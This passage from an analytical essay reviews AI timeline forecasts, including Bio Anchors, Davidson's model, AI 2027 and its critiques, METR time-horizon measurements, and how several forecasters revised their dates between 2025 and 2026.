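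The 16-month figure was an accurate report of Hernandez and Brown's finding. The premise error was to apply it to a different kind of task and then adjust it in the wrong direction, which a fact-checker would not usually catch.

When Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, the median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. Better inputs account for only part of the difference from Bio Anchors, whose median was 2053. Davidson had already moved that date to 2043 by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the steady-growth formula, faster growth alone would shorten the 33 years between 2020 and 2053 to about 18, moving the median to 2038.

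### The anchors and the range

The anchors attracted more ridicule than any other part of the report. To estimate the computation in evolution, for example, Cotra counted only nematode worms, on the grounds that other animals added a negligible amount. She also had to guess how far ahead an AI must be able to plan, and tried versions based on seconds, weeks and years. Astral Codex Ten suggests the right answer may be a few weeks to a few months, which would make several of her versions wrong by a factor of ten or more. But the forecast dates apparently change little when only the most plausible anchor is kept, which would make the odd anchors surface errors.

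*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, arguing that estimating the computation needed was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It is hard to say who is right, because nobody will know how much computation transformative AI needs until someone builds it. An error of one order of magnitude would matter little, but the anchors span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and an error of five would move the forecast date by nine years at the growth rate Cotra used. Alexander bases his view that the anchors were about right partly on a feeling about how far AI still has to go.

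Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, made a less prominent criticism that has held up well. He argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because she had entered single values for important inputs instead of ranges. He also expected training methods to improve faster than she did, though he had two more years of data. Her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely. Using ranges would have made both early and late dates more probable, so the error did not bias the forecast in a single direction.

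Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole forecasting method. He expected that either existing AI methods would succeed before the 2050s or researchers would discover new ones that made her calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks events have supported the earlier date but have not yet shown that a new method is needed.

Alexander's verdict that the corrected model did well is based on comparing its date of 2030 with what informed people now expect, because human-level AI had not arrived when he wrote. The model may be good, but matching current opinion after someone has corrected its inputs is not a successful prediction. Alexander also co-wrote "AI 2027", so he is not a neutral judge of short timelines.

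### The criticism of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, describes a detailed scenario in which AI companies fully automate coding and then reach superintelligence during 2027. These events were less than three years away, so this was a short-range forecast.

The authors' mode for this, the single most likely year, was 2027. Many readers took it for the median, the date by which the authors thought this was more likely than not. The medians were later, as the authors explained in a note added in November 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, and that other authors' medians ranged into the early 2030s.

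The main technical criticism, from June 2025, was of the model behind the dates. The model relied partly on METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that about four. Infinitely many doublings would take 5/0.1 = 50 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite just over four years from the start.

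This means the date depends surprisingly little on how capable AI is today. For example, if automating coding requires ten more doublings, it would require twenty if present AI were 1,000 times less capable.

| Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |

A thousandfold mistake about present AI would move the forecast date by more than four years if doubling is steady, but by less than one year if doubling accelerates. In the accelerating version, the date depends mostly on the assumed acceleration and very little on the present level of AI.

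The forecast therefore assumes the acceleration, and removing that assumption gives a later date. It is less clear whether the assumption was an error. Doublings did speed up between 2024 and 2025, but a short run of faster doublings is weak evidence that each one will always be faster than the last.

One of the model's authors accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to make several changes to the write-up, but disagreed about method. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced the original with a new model. In the group's August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that its method based on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what time horizon would amount to automated coding, or even whether any finite one would, and people disagreed strongly about the acceleration. They added methods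 based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their software engineers. These were also problems with premises, but the update moved the group's forecast dates only slightly earlier.

### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

*AI 2027* included many precise predictions for 2025 so that people could check them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, more data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

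The authors graded their own predictions, and the overall figure depends on how they combined the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, but averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the authors' own estimate, AI sped up work only 17% as much as they had predicted. In a reply there, a member of the AI 2027 team pointed out that the leading AI companies' revenue, which was 80% of the predicted level in the February grading, had since exceeded the prediction.

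### How the authors' dates moved

The authors' dates became later during 2025 and then earlier again.

| Forecast made | Whose forecast | Milestone | Likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Rapid self-improvement by AI | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 |
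| November 2026 | All authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that the company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

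The November change was the largest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, attribute it mainly to a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was therefore speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the original scenario. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

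The new dates don't show that "AI 2027" was right and its technical critics were wrong, because they come neither from the model the critics attacked nor straightforwardly from its replacement. In August, even the most aggressive version of the newer model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. One of their new forecasts keeps only the model's simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure, which gives a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. That method relies heavily on a part of the model's range that its builders had considered very unlikely. Simpler extrapolations, which don't use the model, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

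The update also depends on how fast Anthropic is progressing now, which outsiders can hardly check. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times Anthropic's past rate. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in log terms, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2 at the low end and 2.4 at the high end. A mistake about the current rate would be a premise error, and if the true rate is near the low end, correcting the mistake would move the forecast later again.

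### Experts who expected slower progress

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, followed the same evidence closely and expected slower progress than the scenario's authors did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in August 2025 that the time horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought an even larger jump quite plausible. Because it hadn't happened, Greenblatt lowered the estimated probability of AI fully automating AI research before 2028, which Greenblatt thought would probably take a breakthrough that broke the existing trend.

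Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* likewise argued that Anthropic's prediction, which is not yet due, was unlikely to come true. AI company leaders were the main exception to the underestimates Todd found. They were mostly a little too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026.

Greenblatt has since revised towards faster progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering), Greenblatt explains having expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be around 20 times as long, and perhaps more than 100. Greenblatt had detailed technical knowledge but held a mistaken premise, and correcting it moved the forecast earlier.

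Cotra's more recent forecasts were wrong in the same direction. On 14 January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40. Her median allowed for some acceleration, since steady doubling at the historical rate implied a little under 20 hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already looked much too low and raised it to over 100 hours.

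By March Cotra worked at METR, which produces the measurements, so her error is hard to blame on ignorance of the details. The measurements were also becoming less precise, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour figure. But even a perfect measurement in January would have corrected only her starting level. The time horizon had to double more than four times to get from five hours to 100 within a year, and the history she relied on implied fewer than two doublings in that time.
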